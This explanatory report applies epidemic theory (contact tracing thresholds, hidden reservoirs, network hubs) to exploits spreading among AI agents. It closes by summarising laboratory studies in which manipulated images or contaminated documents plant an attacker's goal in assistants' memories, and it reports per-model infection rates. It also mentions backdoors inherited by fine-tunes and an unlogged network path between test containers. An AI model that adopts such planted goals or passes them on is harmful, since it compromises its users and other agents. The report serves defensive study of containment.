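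When each node has more links, tracing must be faster but can work with alarms from a smaller share of cases. Doubling n from 10 to 20 with the same transmission rate per link raises R0 from 2 to 4.5 and the critical rate at q = 1 from 3.3 to about 20. The minimum alarm share falls from 5.3% to 3.9% because each infected node has more neighbours that might raise an alarm. Limiting how many peers an agent can message would therefore give tracers more time, but they would need alarms from a slightly larger share of cases.

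These figures come from an approximation. The published check compares the formula with numerical solutions of the same pair equations, in which outbreaks grow below the critical rate and shrink above it. That confirms the algebra but doesn't test the equations against simulated outbreaks on actual networks. The minimum alarm share is probably the least reliable result, because very fast tracing removes whole groups of neighbours together, and the pair equations treat neighbours as independent.

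The model also leaves out the latent period and clustering of contacts, and it assumes that contacts are stable. A node alerts the neighbours it has after its alarm, so it alerts the right ones only if its neighbours have not changed. De Meijere and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for households and workplaces. It would suit agents that work in a fixed team, but not an agent that exchanges only one message with a stranger's agent.

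### What the assumption of fast tracing leaves out

The older formula in the table comes from Eames and Keeling (2003), in *Contact tracing and disease control*, who introduced the four-state model. They assumed that every case raises an alarm and that tracing runs on a much shorter timescale than the disease. Their critical rate is

```
c_EK = a·(R0 − 1)·n/(n − 1)
```

At q = 1, the newer formula gives a necessary rate that is larger by a factor of 1 + R0/a. When R0 is 2, the older formula understates the rate by a factor of 3 if tracing activity lasts as long as an average infection (a = 1), and by a factor of 21 if it lasts ten times as long (a = 0.1). At the same R0, the two formulas agree to within 10% only if tracing activity lasts no more than a twentieth as long as an average infection.

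The two formulas differ most for slow, persistent tracing. In the older formula, tracing that never stops works however slow it is, because the critical rate falls to zero along with a. In the newer one, when tracing never stops, the critical rate for n = 10, R0 = 2 and q = 1 falls only from 3.3 to 2.2. Persistent tracing eventually finds every contact, but by then most of them have finished infecting others.

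Both papers also express the requirement as c/(c + a), the share of contacts that tracing must reach. For n = 10 and R0 = 2, the older formula gives 53%. For large n it approaches 1 − 1/R0, the same limit that Boldrini and colleagues obtain for instantaneous tracing. The newer formula gives 77% at a = 1 and 96% at a = 0.1.

De Meijere and colleagues think the fast-tracing assumption may be reasonable for sexually transmitted infections, which were the main targets of tracing programmes before COVID-19 and often keep people infectious for a long time. It is a poor assumption for an exploit that an agent can pass on in its next message.

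### Two meanings of coverage

The minimum alarm share of 5.3% at R0 = 2 and the 81% coverage that the closed-form condition requires measure different things, although the papers call both "coverage". In the closed-form condition, coverage (α) is the share of nodes that the tracing system can see, while the alarm share (q) in the network model is the share of infected nodes that raise an alarm without being traced first. The network model assumes that tracing can reach every infected neighbour, so its α is always 100%.

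A company that logs every message between its agents but rarely detects a compromise has high α and low q, while one with an excellent detector but logs for only half of its agents has low α and high q. The 5.3% figure applies only to the first company, and only if its notices travel extremely fast.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Even with full coverage and every notice timely, the closed-form condition requires an alarm share above 50% at R0 = 2. The rest of the gap comes from how far one alarm reaches. In the closed-form model, an alarm reaches only the people the case infected. In the network model, every traced node's neighbours are immediately traced too, which can include the node that infected it as well as those it infected. One alarm can therefore lead to the isolation of a whole connected group of cases, including many that would never have raised an alarm.

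For AI deployments, this supports automatic tracing over several steps. The closed-form threshold is the better guide if an operator isolates a compromised agent's contacts and waits to see which misbehave. If the operator's system can immediately identify the compromised contacts and trace their contacts in turn, the network model fits better. Neither threshold covers chained tracing when some nodes are invisible.

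### Waiting for a second alarm

To avoid disconnecting healthy services over a false alarm, an operator might wait until two separate contacts of an agent have raised alarms. De Meijere and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind, which they intended as a model of people who are reluctant to respond to a single warning. Its minimum alarm share is

```
q_min = 2·(R0 − 1)/(n·R0 − 2)
```

For n = 10 and R0 = 2, at least 11% of cases must raise an alarm for containment if tracing waits for two notices, about twice the share needed if it acts on one. If one case in ten raises an alarm, tracing after one notice can in principle contain the outbreak, but tracing after two cannot, however fast it is.

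The two alarms also have to be active at the same time. If each node stops tracing soon after its alarm, an infected node rarely has two tracing neighbours at once, so an operator using this rule should keep old alarms open. Using both rules together helps only slightly more than using one, because they tend to find the same nodes. Requiring a second alarm reduces false positives but misses more cases. The model has no false alarms, so it cannot be used to judge when that trade-off is worthwhile.

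### The race between notices and the latent period

The network model has no latent period, so it cannot show how much time tracers have while an exploit incubates. Two other papers address this by following the tree of infections from one case to the next.

In the simplest version of the model by Ball and colleagues, all infectious periods have the same length and traced cases don't name their own contacts. The result then depends only on the difference between the tracing delay and the latent period, not on either one separately. An exploit with a latent period of ten minutes and a tracing delay of fifteen is as hard to control as one with no latent period and a tracing delay of five.

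Their formula gives the highest R0 that tracing can control when every untraced case names everyone it infected. If notifying a contact takes as long as the latent period, the limit is 1.41, as it is when both are zero. If it takes half an infectious period less than the latent period, the limit rises to 2.83. If it takes half an infectious period more, the limit falls to 1.10, and tracing achieves almost nothing. If it takes a full infectious period less than the latent period, the notice always arrives before the contact can infect anyone, so tracing can control any R0.

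These calculations give each contact of a case an independent delay. Ball and colleagues also tried giving all of a case's contacts the same delay, and it made little difference. An operator can therefore send a case's notices in one batch without losing much, as long as batching doesn't delay them.

Müller and Koopmann (2016), in *The effect of delay on contact tracing*, include tracing in both directions. Forward tracing looks for the people a case infected, and backward tracing looks for the person who infected the case. A share q of cases raises an alarm when their infectious period ends, and tracing then finds each contact with probability p after a delay T. With no latent period and a fixed delay, the reproduction number falls to approximately

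```
R = R0 − ½·p·q·R0·(R0 + 1)·e^(−γT)
```

where 1/γ is the average infectious period. The approximation is good when p is small, up to about 0.3. Only first steps count at this level of accuracy, because the chance of tracing a chain of two links is p², which is negligible.

With R0 = 2, p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, tracing without delay lowers the reproduction number to about 1.2. With a delay of half an infectious period it is 1.5, with one full period 1.7, and with two periods 1.9. Each additional infectious period of delay removes 63% of the remaining benefit.

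Random delays do less damage than fixed ones with the same average. If T follows an exponential distribution, the factor e^(−γT) becomes 1/(1 + γT), where T is now the average delay. An average delay of two infectious periods then leaves the reproduction number at 1.7, compared with 1.9 for a fixed delay. The number is lower because, relative to a notice at the average delay, an early notice prevents more infections than an equally late one allows. Very long delays for individual cases should still be avoided, since tracing those cases takes as much effort as tracing any other and achieves almost nothing.

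In the formula above, the R0 in the bracket comes from backward tracing and the 1 from forward tracing, so at R0 = 2, finding the source of a case contributes twice as much as finding the people that case infected. A latent period gives forward tracing a head start, which can nearly double its effect if notices are fast enough. But it delays backward tracing, because the people the source infected take longer to become infectious and raise an alarm.

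Müller and Koopmann conclude that backward tracing contributes more than forward tracing whenever the notice takes longer than the latent period. This conclusion relies on an error in one of their simplified formulas, which adds the latent period to the delay in the forward term instead of subtracting it. Under their general formula, backward tracing contributes more in this case only if R0 is greater than e^(2γL), where L is the latent period. At R0 = 2, the latent period must be shorter than about a third of the infectious period. Their conclusion still holds for an agent that forwards an exploit immediately, but forward tracing contributes more for an assistant that carries an attack in memory for a long time before passing it on.

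The first formula multiplies the alarm share by the probability of finding a contact, so a 10% improvement in either has the same effect. Müller and Koopmann recommend improving those two first as long as the delay is much shorter than the latent or infectious period. Faster notices become the priority when the infection is fast, and they warn that tracing may be the wrong measure if it is too fast.

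### Reaction times for computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, raised the same problem more than twenty years ago. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how fast a response would have to be, and how much of the internet it would have to cover, to contain one (*Internet Quarantine*, 2003). Their main example was Code-Red v2, which infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours on 19 July 2001, with a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. All of these computers ran the same Microsoft web server with the same known weakness, much as many deployments run the same AI model.

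Code-Red chose its targets at random from all internet addresses, so it came close to even mixing, and its victims had no stable contacts to trace. Moore and colleagues therefore studied two other ways to contain it. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, which amounts to isolation. Content filtering blocks any traffic that matches a signature of the worm. They count the time needed to detect the attack, tell every participant and activate the block as part of the reaction time.

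Blacklisting has to block each infected computer separately, while a single signature stops every copy of the worm, so blacklisting requires a faster reaction. In the simulations, an average worm like Code-Red infected 55% of vulnerable computers within four hours. If it started from one computer among 360,000, each infected computer caused about 3.2 new infections an hour. Each computer can infect others until it is blocked, so the reaction time for blacklisting has to be under about 19 minutes to keep the reproduction number below 1.

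A filter that every network applies at the same moment stops the outbreak at its current size. At the same pace, that would be about 26 computers after one hour, 660 after two and 16,000 after three. Filtering therefore leaves hours to respond, compared with minutes for blacklisting, though waiting from the second hour to the third would add about 15,000 infections. The closest equivalent for AI is a classifier that recognises an exploit and blocks it in every conversation on a hosted model. Like the worm's signature, it would fail if the exploit changed form as it spread.

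Planning for an average outbreak is unsafe because a worm that happens to find several vulnerable computers early grows faster than the equations predict. In one in twenty simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected more than 80% of vulnerable computers after four hours. Moore and colleagues therefore based their containment results on the infection level that 95% of simulated outbreaks stayed below.

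Repairs came far too slowly to help. It took sixteen days to repair most of the affected computers, and thousands still had the weakness six weeks later. Each owner had to install the update, as the owner of a downloaded AI model would have to.

Moore and colleagues conclude that containment has to work automatically within minutes and block nearly all paths across the internet. They found that, for most realistic deployments, some aggressive worms would escape anyway. The time available shrinks in proportion to the worm's speed. A worm that probed ten times as many addresses per second as Code-Red would reduce the time limit for blacklisting from 19 minutes to less than two. Worm designs that researchers had described by 2003 could have taken only a few minutes to infect more computers than Code-Red did, before most people would have known an outbreak had begun.

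## Thresholds when part of the network is hidden

A fast recall helps only with deployments that somebody can reach. If an exploit spreads among downloaded copies that the developer cannot list, the outbreak may continue after the developer has isolated every case on its own servers. Whether it does depends on how many new cases the hosted and downloaded deployments each cause within their own group and in the other.

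### The next-generation matrix

Epidemiologists record those numbers in the next-generation matrix K. *The pluses and minuses of R0* (Roberts, 2007) defines this matrix for any number of types of case. The entry k₁₂ is the average number of type 1 cases that one type 2 case causes when everyone is susceptible. The table gives invented numbers for an exploit that spreads among hosted deployments (type 1) and independent copies (type 2).

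| | Caused by one hosted case | Caused by one copy case |
|---|---|---|
| New hosted cases | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| New copy cases | 0.3 | 0.9 |

One hosted case leads on average to 1.8 cases in the next generation, 3.03 in the one after and 4.95 in the third. The growth factor falls from 1.8 to 1.63 over these three steps, because copies make up more of each generation and cause fewer cases than hosted deployments do. It settles at 1.59, when about 70% of new cases are hosted. This final growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of K, and it is R0 for the mixed population. With two types,

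```
R0 = ½·[k₁₁ + k₂₂ + √((k₁₁ − k₂₂)² + 4·k₁₂·k₂₁)]
```

Roberts warns that R0 averages over all types, so it does not give the effort needed when control reaches only one of them. With an R0 of 1.59, preventing 37% of transmission is enough to contain the spread if the 37% applies to both groups. If operators prevent 37% of the transmission from hosted cases and none from copies, the growth factor is still 1.12.

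The right quantity here is the type reproduction number T, which Roberts and Heesterbeek introduced in *A new method for estimating the effort required*. It counts the hosted cases that one hosted case causes, both directly and through chains of copies:

```
T = k₁₁ + k₁₂·k₂₁/(1 − k₂₂)
```

In the example, a hosted case causes 1.5 hosted cases directly. It also causes 0.3 copy cases, each of which starts a chain of ten copy cases on average, and each case in the chain causes 0.2 hosted cases. These chains add 0.6 hosted cases, so T is 2.1. Operators therefore have to prevent 1 − 1/2.1, or 52%, of the transmission from hosted cases.

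### The limit on any recall

Suppose operators isolate every visible case the moment it is infected. The jailbreak can then spread only through chains that stay within the hidden part of the network, which the entries of K for spread between hidden cases describe. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix formed by those entries is above 1, the outbreak continues, and no improvement to detection, tracing or isolation among visible deployments can stop it. For two groups, *Structure of epidemic models* (Kuniya, 2021) states that control restricted to group 1 fails if k₂₂ is above 1.

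In the example, perfect isolation of hosted cases leaves a reproduction number of 0.9 among the copies. Each introduction then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, copy cases, including the first. Wu and colleagues give the general formula for the expected size of such a cascade. Their formula also counts the two hosted cases that the ten copies infect, which operators immediately isolate.

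If each copy case causes 1.2 copy cases instead of 0.9, no action on the hosted side can end the outbreak, even though R0 rises only from 1.59 to 1.64. An investigator who knew R0 to within 5% could not tell the two situations apart. The formula for T no longer applies, because the chains of copies it adds up never end. It still gives a value of 1.2, which misleadingly looks easier to control than 2.1.

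With even mixing, a share 1 − α of all new cases is hidden, so each hidden case causes (1 − α)·R0 hidden cases. This is below 1 when

```
α > 1 − 1/R0
```

This is the same as Boldrini and colleagues' ideal limit for tracing, but here it is a minimum for any method that acts only on visible deployments, whether or not it finds cases by tracing.

High coverage is not enough to contain an outbreak if the hidden deployments interact mainly with each other. Suppose R0 is 2 and operators can see 95% of deployments, but hidden cases cause 60% of their infections in other hidden deployments. The hidden part then has a reproduction number of 1.2 and sustains the outbreak by itself.

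A developer in this position can still protect its own users. *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats*, which deals with diseases that cross between animal species, distinguishes controlling disease in the population one wants to protect, controlling it in the reservoir that keeps infecting that population, and blocking transmission between the two. A filter on what hosted agents accept from outside would block transmission. If it stopped three quarters of the infections from copies, each infected copy would infect an average of 0.05 hosted agents instead of 0.2. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* also distinguishes protection from elimination. Blocking can work before anyone has identified the whole reservoir, but eliminating the infection requires action inside it.

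### Hidden connections

An operator may know every deployment and still not know which ones exchange messages. Zhang and Britton model a human version of this problem, in which people infect both their neighbours in a social network and strangers they meet at random. Interviewers can trace only network neighbours, because few people can name the strangers they meet. An app can trace both kinds of contact, but only when both people use it.

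The method classifies each case by how the person was infected, whether they use the app, and whether a tracing link connects them to their infector. This gives three types of case for interviews alone, six for the app alone and eight for both. Each of these three setups has its own matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number (R_M, R_D and R_MD, respectively).

Delay enters through the time a traced person spends infecting others. Every infectious period has the same length, and diagnosis comes at its end. If U is the time from a contact's infection to the infector's diagnosis, D the tracing delay and L the latent period, the contact is infectious for

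```
max(0, U + D − L)
```

up to the full infectious period. U is equally likely to take any value between zero and that period. With Zhang and Britton's COVID-19 values of five infectious days and four latent days, an interview that reaches the contact after three days reduces the average infectious time from 5 days to 1.6. An instant app notice reduces it to 0.1 days.

Without a latent period, a traced case would stay infectious for 2.5 days with the instant notice and 4.6 days with the interview. If agents forward an exploit immediately, a notice that takes 60% of the active period would therefore prevent only 8% of a traced agent's infections.

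At R0 = 3, with half of transmission between network neighbours, even instant and complete interviews cannot bring R_M below 1, because each case infects an average of 1.5 strangers whom an interviewer has no link to follow. More generally, if unrecorded connections carry a share u of transmission and u·R0 is above 1, tracing alone cannot succeed. This parallels the limit for hidden deployments, except that a monitor that watches behaviour can still catch a visible deployment with hidden connections.

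The app misses every contact that involves a non-user, and Zhang and Britton report that at least 60% of people must use it even if testing finds every case. Solving their equations gives a required uptake of about 68% at R0 = 1.5 and 93% at R0 = 3, close to the 67% and 91% from the closed-form threshold when every notice is timely. Interviews do better than the app when uptake is low because only one of the two people in a contact has to cooperate.

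Agents can have unrecorded connections too. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, in which each run is supposed to be independent. In one set-up, two runs in separate software containers could exchange data over a network that the default settings created. A log of the agents' official messages would not have recorded this exchange. Disabling the receiving container's network closed the path. The experiment used no AI model, so it shows that the path existed but not that agents would find it.

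### Networks with large hubs

Connections are often uneven as well as hidden. In a network, an infection reaches a node with many links more often than a node with few, and that node can then pass it on to many others. Zhang and Britton give the average number of further neighbours that a person infected through the network can infect:

```
μ − 1 + σ²/μ
```

where μ is the average number of links per node and σ² is the variance.

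In a hypothetical network, 99% of agents have 4 links and 1% are hubs with 104, for an average of 5. If an exploit crosses each link with probability 0.2, its R0 is about 4.8. If every agent had exactly 5 links, the same exploit would have an R0 of 0.8 and die out.

In some network models, the variance in the number of connections per node grows without limit as the network gets larger. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in 2001 that the transmission probability needed for an outbreak then approaches zero. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are low but not zero.

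The percentage of agents covered means little in such a network unless we also know which agents they are. Hubs make up 1% of agents in the invented network. If its links are random, immediately isolating only the infected hubs reduces the reproduction number to about 0.5. If the hubs are hidden, they infect each other often enough to give a reproduction number of 4.3, so containment fails even when the other 99% of agents are covered.

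Tracing can find hubs without a map of the network. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) shows that the probability of reaching a node with k links by following a random link is proportional to k times the share of such nodes. Tracing a case back to its infector replaces the factor k with k(k − 1), or roughly k², because a node that has infected many others is the source of many cases. In the invented network, hubs make up 1% of all agents, but the chance of reaching one is 21% when following a random link and 90% when tracing a random case to its source.

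Investigators often don't know who infected whom. Kojaku and colleagues therefore suggest isolating the people who appear most often among the contacts of known cases. In their simulated network of 250,000 people, tracing reduced the epidemic's peak by more than 70%. In a network of 567 students, it reduced the peak by about 50%, compared with 15% for isolating known cases alone. The 2026 review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* repeats these figures.

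Kojaku and colleagues' estimates of how many infections each isolation prevents are probably much too high. Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, point out that the original study first ran each epidemic to its end and then deleted everyone whose infection traced back to an isolated case. Many of those people would have caught the infection from someone else. When Juul and Strogatz ran tracing and the epidemic at the same time, each isolation prevented one or two infections, compared with about 20 in the original study. Repeating the original method in their own model gave 24, which confirms that the method caused the difference.

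The k² result still holds, but finding more hubs doesn't always prevent more infections. In Juul and Strogatz's simulations, backward tracing left about 1% fewer people infected than forward tracing when infectiousness was constant. When infectiousness peaked around the start of symptoms, as in COVID-19, backward tracing left about 2% more infected. By the time a person has symptoms, whoever infected them may have already infected most of the people they will infect. These differences are small partly because the simulated tracers found only 5% of cases directly and isolated at most 30 people a day.

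### When a shared model or service is a hub

A service is a hub for contagion if it keeps what one agent writes and delivers it to others. Examples include shared document stores, message boards and databases that many agents can edit. Kojaku and colleagues treat gatherings of people as hubs too, and find that tracing detects a gathering of k people with a probability roughly proportional to k². An investigator who lists the services that compromised agents have used would likewise expect a contaminated service to appear often. Closing it cuts every path through it at once, but it also interrupts everyone who uses it.

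A hosted model that keeps each conversation separate is not a hub in this sense, even if millions of people use it. Nothing passes between sessions through the model itself. The parent of a family of fine-tunes is not a hub either, because it has no contact with them after they are made.

Shared models can therefore mislead anyone who looks for common contacts. If half of all deployments run on one model, about half of the cases will too, even if the model has nothing to do with the outbreak. The investigator has to compare the model's share among cases with its share among healthy deployments. A higher share among cases doesn't prove transmission, since the model may be more vulnerable. Wu and colleagues similarly note that agents that converge on the same behaviour may have received the same inputs or discovered the behaviour independently.

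According to *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, the best nodes for observing the overall state of a networked system tend not to be the central ones. A recall team might therefore isolate a busy service first but still need monitors on less central ones.

### Reaching owners whom nobody can list

A public notice can reach the hidden part of the network without a list of who is in it. The developer announces which versions are affected and how to repair them, and owners check their own copies. This avoids the main weakness of tracing, which needs a record of both ends of a connection. If 30% of owners repair their copies, those copies are protected from every source, even if no one knows their contacts.

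Owners may need to repair only a small share of copies. If operators isolate all hosted cases and each copy case causes 1.2 further copy cases, spread among copies falls below the threshold once owners have repaired more than 17% of them. If isolation is imperfect, owners must repair more. In the invented example, which uses the same 1.2, operators must prevent 63% of the transmission from hosted cases if owners repair 20% of copies, and 43% if owners repair 30%. Repairing copies alone would not be enough, however many owners repaired, because each hosted case causes 1.5 further hosted cases.

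These percentages assume that the repairs are made early. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a study of how epidemics spread between social groups, gives the corresponding share for a target group as 1 − 1/T and requires those people to be immune or isolated from the start. But a notice takes time to work, and repairs after the Code-Red worm came far too late to stop it.

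A notice also helps only if the owner hears about it, recognises that their model descends from an affected one, and has a repair that works on that fine-tune. Some owners won't want the repair, particularly if they downloaded the model to avoid its maker's safeguards. If the people who ignore notices exchange files mainly with each other, they can keep an outbreak going even when the overall response rate is high.

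Attackers can read a public notice more easily than a private one, and may use it to find copies that nobody has repaired. The developer can limit this risk by naming the affected versions without describing the exploit. A recall can therefore combine private notices for contacts known from tracing with a public notice for everyone else.

### Estimating what is missing

Before relying on either method, a recall team would want to know how much of the network is hidden, which it could estimate by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internet scan finds 400 deployments of a model and a survey of companies finds 300, with 60 on both lists. The scan found 20% of the deployments in the survey. If it also found 20% of all deployments, there are about 2,000 in total. The two lists together contain 640 of them, so 68% are hidden.

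This calculation, known as capture–recapture, requires that being on one list does not make a deployment more likely to be on the other. But large public services are easier to find by any method, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Copies on private machines may have no chance of appearing on either list, in which case the estimate leaves them out. Investigators also have to recognise when two entries refer to the same deployment.

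The limit of a recall depends on how many infections hidden deployments cause in each other, so even an exact count of those deployments would not show whether a recall can work. For example, a thousand copies that never exchange files cannot sustain an outbreak.

Cases with no known source are more informative about transmission. With even mixing, the infector of a visible case is hidden with probability 1 − α. If investigators cannot find a source for 30% of visible cases, coverage α is about 70%, and at R0 = 2 the hidden part of the network has a reproduction number of 0.6.

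Without even mixing, the same share can be badly misleading. In the invented example, copies cause 5.5% of hosted cases once the mix of cases has settled. If each copy case causes 1.2 copy cases instead of 0.9, the share rises only to 8.4%, but the outbreak can no longer be controlled from the hosted side. The share is low because copies rarely infect hosted deployments, however often they infect each other.

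The trend is more informative than the share. When operators isolate hosted cases almost immediately, nearly all new hosted cases come from copies, so their number follows the outbreak among the copies. If the reproduction number among the copies is 0.9, the number of new hosted cases falls to 35% of its starting value after ten generations, and if it is 1.2, the number grows about sixfold. This test requires steady detection, because improved monitoring can be mistaken for a growing outbreak. It also requires complete logs, because a hosted agent that infected others without raising an alarm looks the same as a hidden source. People who try a shared jailbreak directly also produce cases with no traceable source.

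*Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* discusses estimates of badgers' type reproduction number that rise the longer researchers observe. The paper notes that this pattern would fit an infection that cattle can sustain on their own, because each badger case could then lead to an endless series of later badger cases through cattle. If an estimate for hosted deployments kept rising in the same way, it would be a warning that copies might sustain the jailbreak on their own.

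The other check is to ring-fence the visible part, which for hosted agents would mean blocking all outside content for a while. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* regards it as categorical evidence of a reservoir if the infection then disappears. If the infection persists, that does not rule out a reservoir, because hosted agents that can sustain the exploit among themselves will stay infected whether or not one exists.

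### Inherited weakness

None of these thresholds applies to a weakness that models inherit, because K counts new compromises and inheriting a weakness only makes a fine-tune susceptible. The relevant quantity is the number of vulnerable descendants, which depends on the family tree and how often training preserves the weakness.

As an invented example, suppose a base model has 100 direct fine-tunes and 200 second-generation ones, and each round of training preserves the weakness with probability 0.8. About 80 first-generation and 128 second-generation models would then be vulnerable, or 208 of the 300. Investigators have to find them through the lineage, which they can do only where model makers have recorded it.

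Contagion has a threshold because isolating some cases also protects deployments that nobody has found. But when models inherit a vulnerability from a base model, isolating one doesn't protect the others, and repairing the base model helps only fine-tunes made from it afterwards. If a recall finds and repairs 90% of the 208 models, about 21 therefore remain as vulnerable as before.

Both calculations apply when an exploit spreads among models that share a weakness. If R0 would be 2 with every deployment vulnerable, and vulnerable deployments mix evenly with the rest, contagion dies out once fewer than half are vulnerable. Repairing models by lineage can therefore end an outbreak between agents before investigators have found every vulnerable model, though the models they missed remain vulnerable to direct attack.

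A hidden behaviour planted in a base model is different because derivatives can inherit the compromise itself. Roberts models a comparable case, hepatitis B, by treating infections from contact and infections at birth as separate types in K. A carrier in that model has fewer than one infected child on average, because the population stays constant. A popular AI model can have hundreds of derivatives, so inheritance alone could increase the number of compromised models.

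R0 then depends partly on what the modeller counts as a new infection, as *The Failure of R0* explains, and the choice is not obvious when a derivative inherits the compromise. Suppose that, on average, a compromised model lasts one month and in that time infects one other model and produces half a compromised derivative. If derivatives count as new cases, R0 is 1.5. If they count as a continuation of their parent's case, it is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. The outbreak grows either way, because both values are above 1, but the targets for control differ. A recall that can block both infections and derivatives has to prevent a third of them, while one that can block only infections has to prevent half of those.

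## Laboratory measurements of spread between AI agents

The thresholds for tracing depend on quantities such as R0, the latent period and the infectious period. Epidemiologists estimate these from patients, but for AI agents the estimates come mainly from laboratory experiments in which researchers compromise one or a few simulated agents and count how many others become compromised.

### The first large simulation

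*Agent Smith*, a 2024 study by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an early open-weight model that accepts text and images. The agents chatted in random pairs. The researchers put a manipulated image into one agent's memory, and the image spread to almost all the others.

The study also derived a threshold. In each round of chats, every agent has one partner, and only one of the two is in a position to pass the image on. Let β be the chance that a carrier in that position infects a clean partner, γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, and c the share of agents that carry the image. Then

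```
dc/dt = ½·β·c·(1−c) − γ·c
```

The image spreads if β > 2γ and dies out otherwise. A carrier can transmit in only half of its chats, so R0 is β/(2γ). If the image infects 80% of the partners it could reach, more than 40% of carriers must recover each round to stop it. Above the threshold, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which equals 1 − 1/R0, as in any model with reinfection.

Later experiments also measured the agent's own behaviour. In *Mind Viruses*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that in these older attacks the memory system stores incoming text and images verbatim, so the software does the copying. In the 2026 experiments, an agent usually has to accept the material, keep it and choose to pass it on, and the spread can fail at each step. The newer studies also replaced random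 chats with shared documents, coding teams and messaging channels.

### Assistants that share only documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, gives the fullest record of an outbreak. In its experiments, an attack can spread between AI assistants only through documents that their users exchange. The assistants ran in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, and all assistants in a run used the same AI model. The main test used 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 assistants and one contaminated document. A separate AI model judged whether each assistant's memory had taken on the attacker's goal.

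| Model | Assistants that took on the goal | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Chance of infection on reading a contaminated document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

The first hop is an assistant that reads the original document, so spread from one agent to another begins at hop 2. Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. After a correction for this, 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains were still active at hop 7. Chains through GPT-5.6 Luna had a 71% chance of surviving each further hop, so about half had ended after two hops.

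Most of the goals in this test were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When every goal would damage security, the share of infected assistants fell to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna but only to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The study also included three larger settings, each with 30 assistants, three contaminated documents and up to 60 time steps. Each model ran once in each setting. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% of those running the other two models. The longest chains had eight hops, but the paper is inconsistent about which models produced them. One passage gives Kimi-K2.6 a maximum of seven hops, while another describes an eight-hop chain in a Kimi-K2.6 run.

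Because the logs record who read what, the study could estimate R directly. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. Each average is based on only 19 to 30 early cases, and the highest depends heavily on a single assistant that infected 19 others. Across all models, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, as the theory of hubs predicts. But in the smaller settings, general measures of the network, such as density and clustering, did not predict how far the attack spread.

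Documents also spread the attack without any further action by the assistant that wrote them. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a document from step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants infected through them made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. In another run, the first assistant to read a contaminated document resisted it, but three later readers did not. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of the 28 cases. Isolating an infected assistant therefore does not stop its documents from infecting others unless someone also finds the documents.

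The attack had two advantages that a real one might lack. It was tuned separately for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and an outside server restored damaged copies. When the researchers tested a version without the server on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, infected assistants left the attack out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

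### Linear growth and the exponential theory

In the 30-assistant runs, total infections rose in nearly a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas in the SEIR model an outbreak multiplies by a constant factor in each generation while nearly everyone is susceptible. The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was ten steps, so each generation added about five cases, however many assistants already carried the attack. Estimating R from this curve alone would give 1, the threshold value, because each generation was the same size as the last. The record of who infected whom gives 1.66 for early cases and less than 1 for later ones.

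*Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests that the line is straight because spread depended on how often documents changed hands, and because R fell as uninfected assistants ran out. Neither is enough to explain it. If each assistant hands over documents at a limited rate, growth is slower but still exponential, because every new carrier writes documents of its own. A shortage of uninfected assistants slows growth towards the end, so it does not explain why the early part of the curve is straight. Growth becomes linear when a fixed source causes most of the infections, as the document from step 5 did.

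The infection curve may largely reflect how quickly the simulation's timetable gave assistants their first turns. Nearly every infected assistant caught the attack on or shortly after its first turn, and the correlation between the time of an assistant's first turn and the time of its infection was 0.96.

The population was also too small to show sustained exponential growth. With an R of 1.66, three initial cases would lead to about 5, 8 and 14 new cases in the next three generations, which is already 30 in total, including the first three. These runs cannot show what would happen among thousands of assistants.

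Whether growth is linear or exponential determines how much an outbreak grows while a recall is delayed. With linear growth at the rate seen here, waiting another ten steps adds five infected assistants, whether the outbreak is small or large. With exponential growth at R = 1.66, each new generation of infections during that wait is two-thirds larger than the one before. Linear growth also changes which action works best. If one document causes most of the infections, deleting it may nearly end the outbreak, while isolating half of the carriers barely slows it.

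The threshold still applies, because it depends on how many new cases each case causes, not on the shape of the curve. But formulas that infer R from growth speed would be unreliable here, and a recall team would do better to reconstruct which agent infected which.

### The chance of infection at each contact

The other studies focus on single contacts and chains of contacts. Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent began with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

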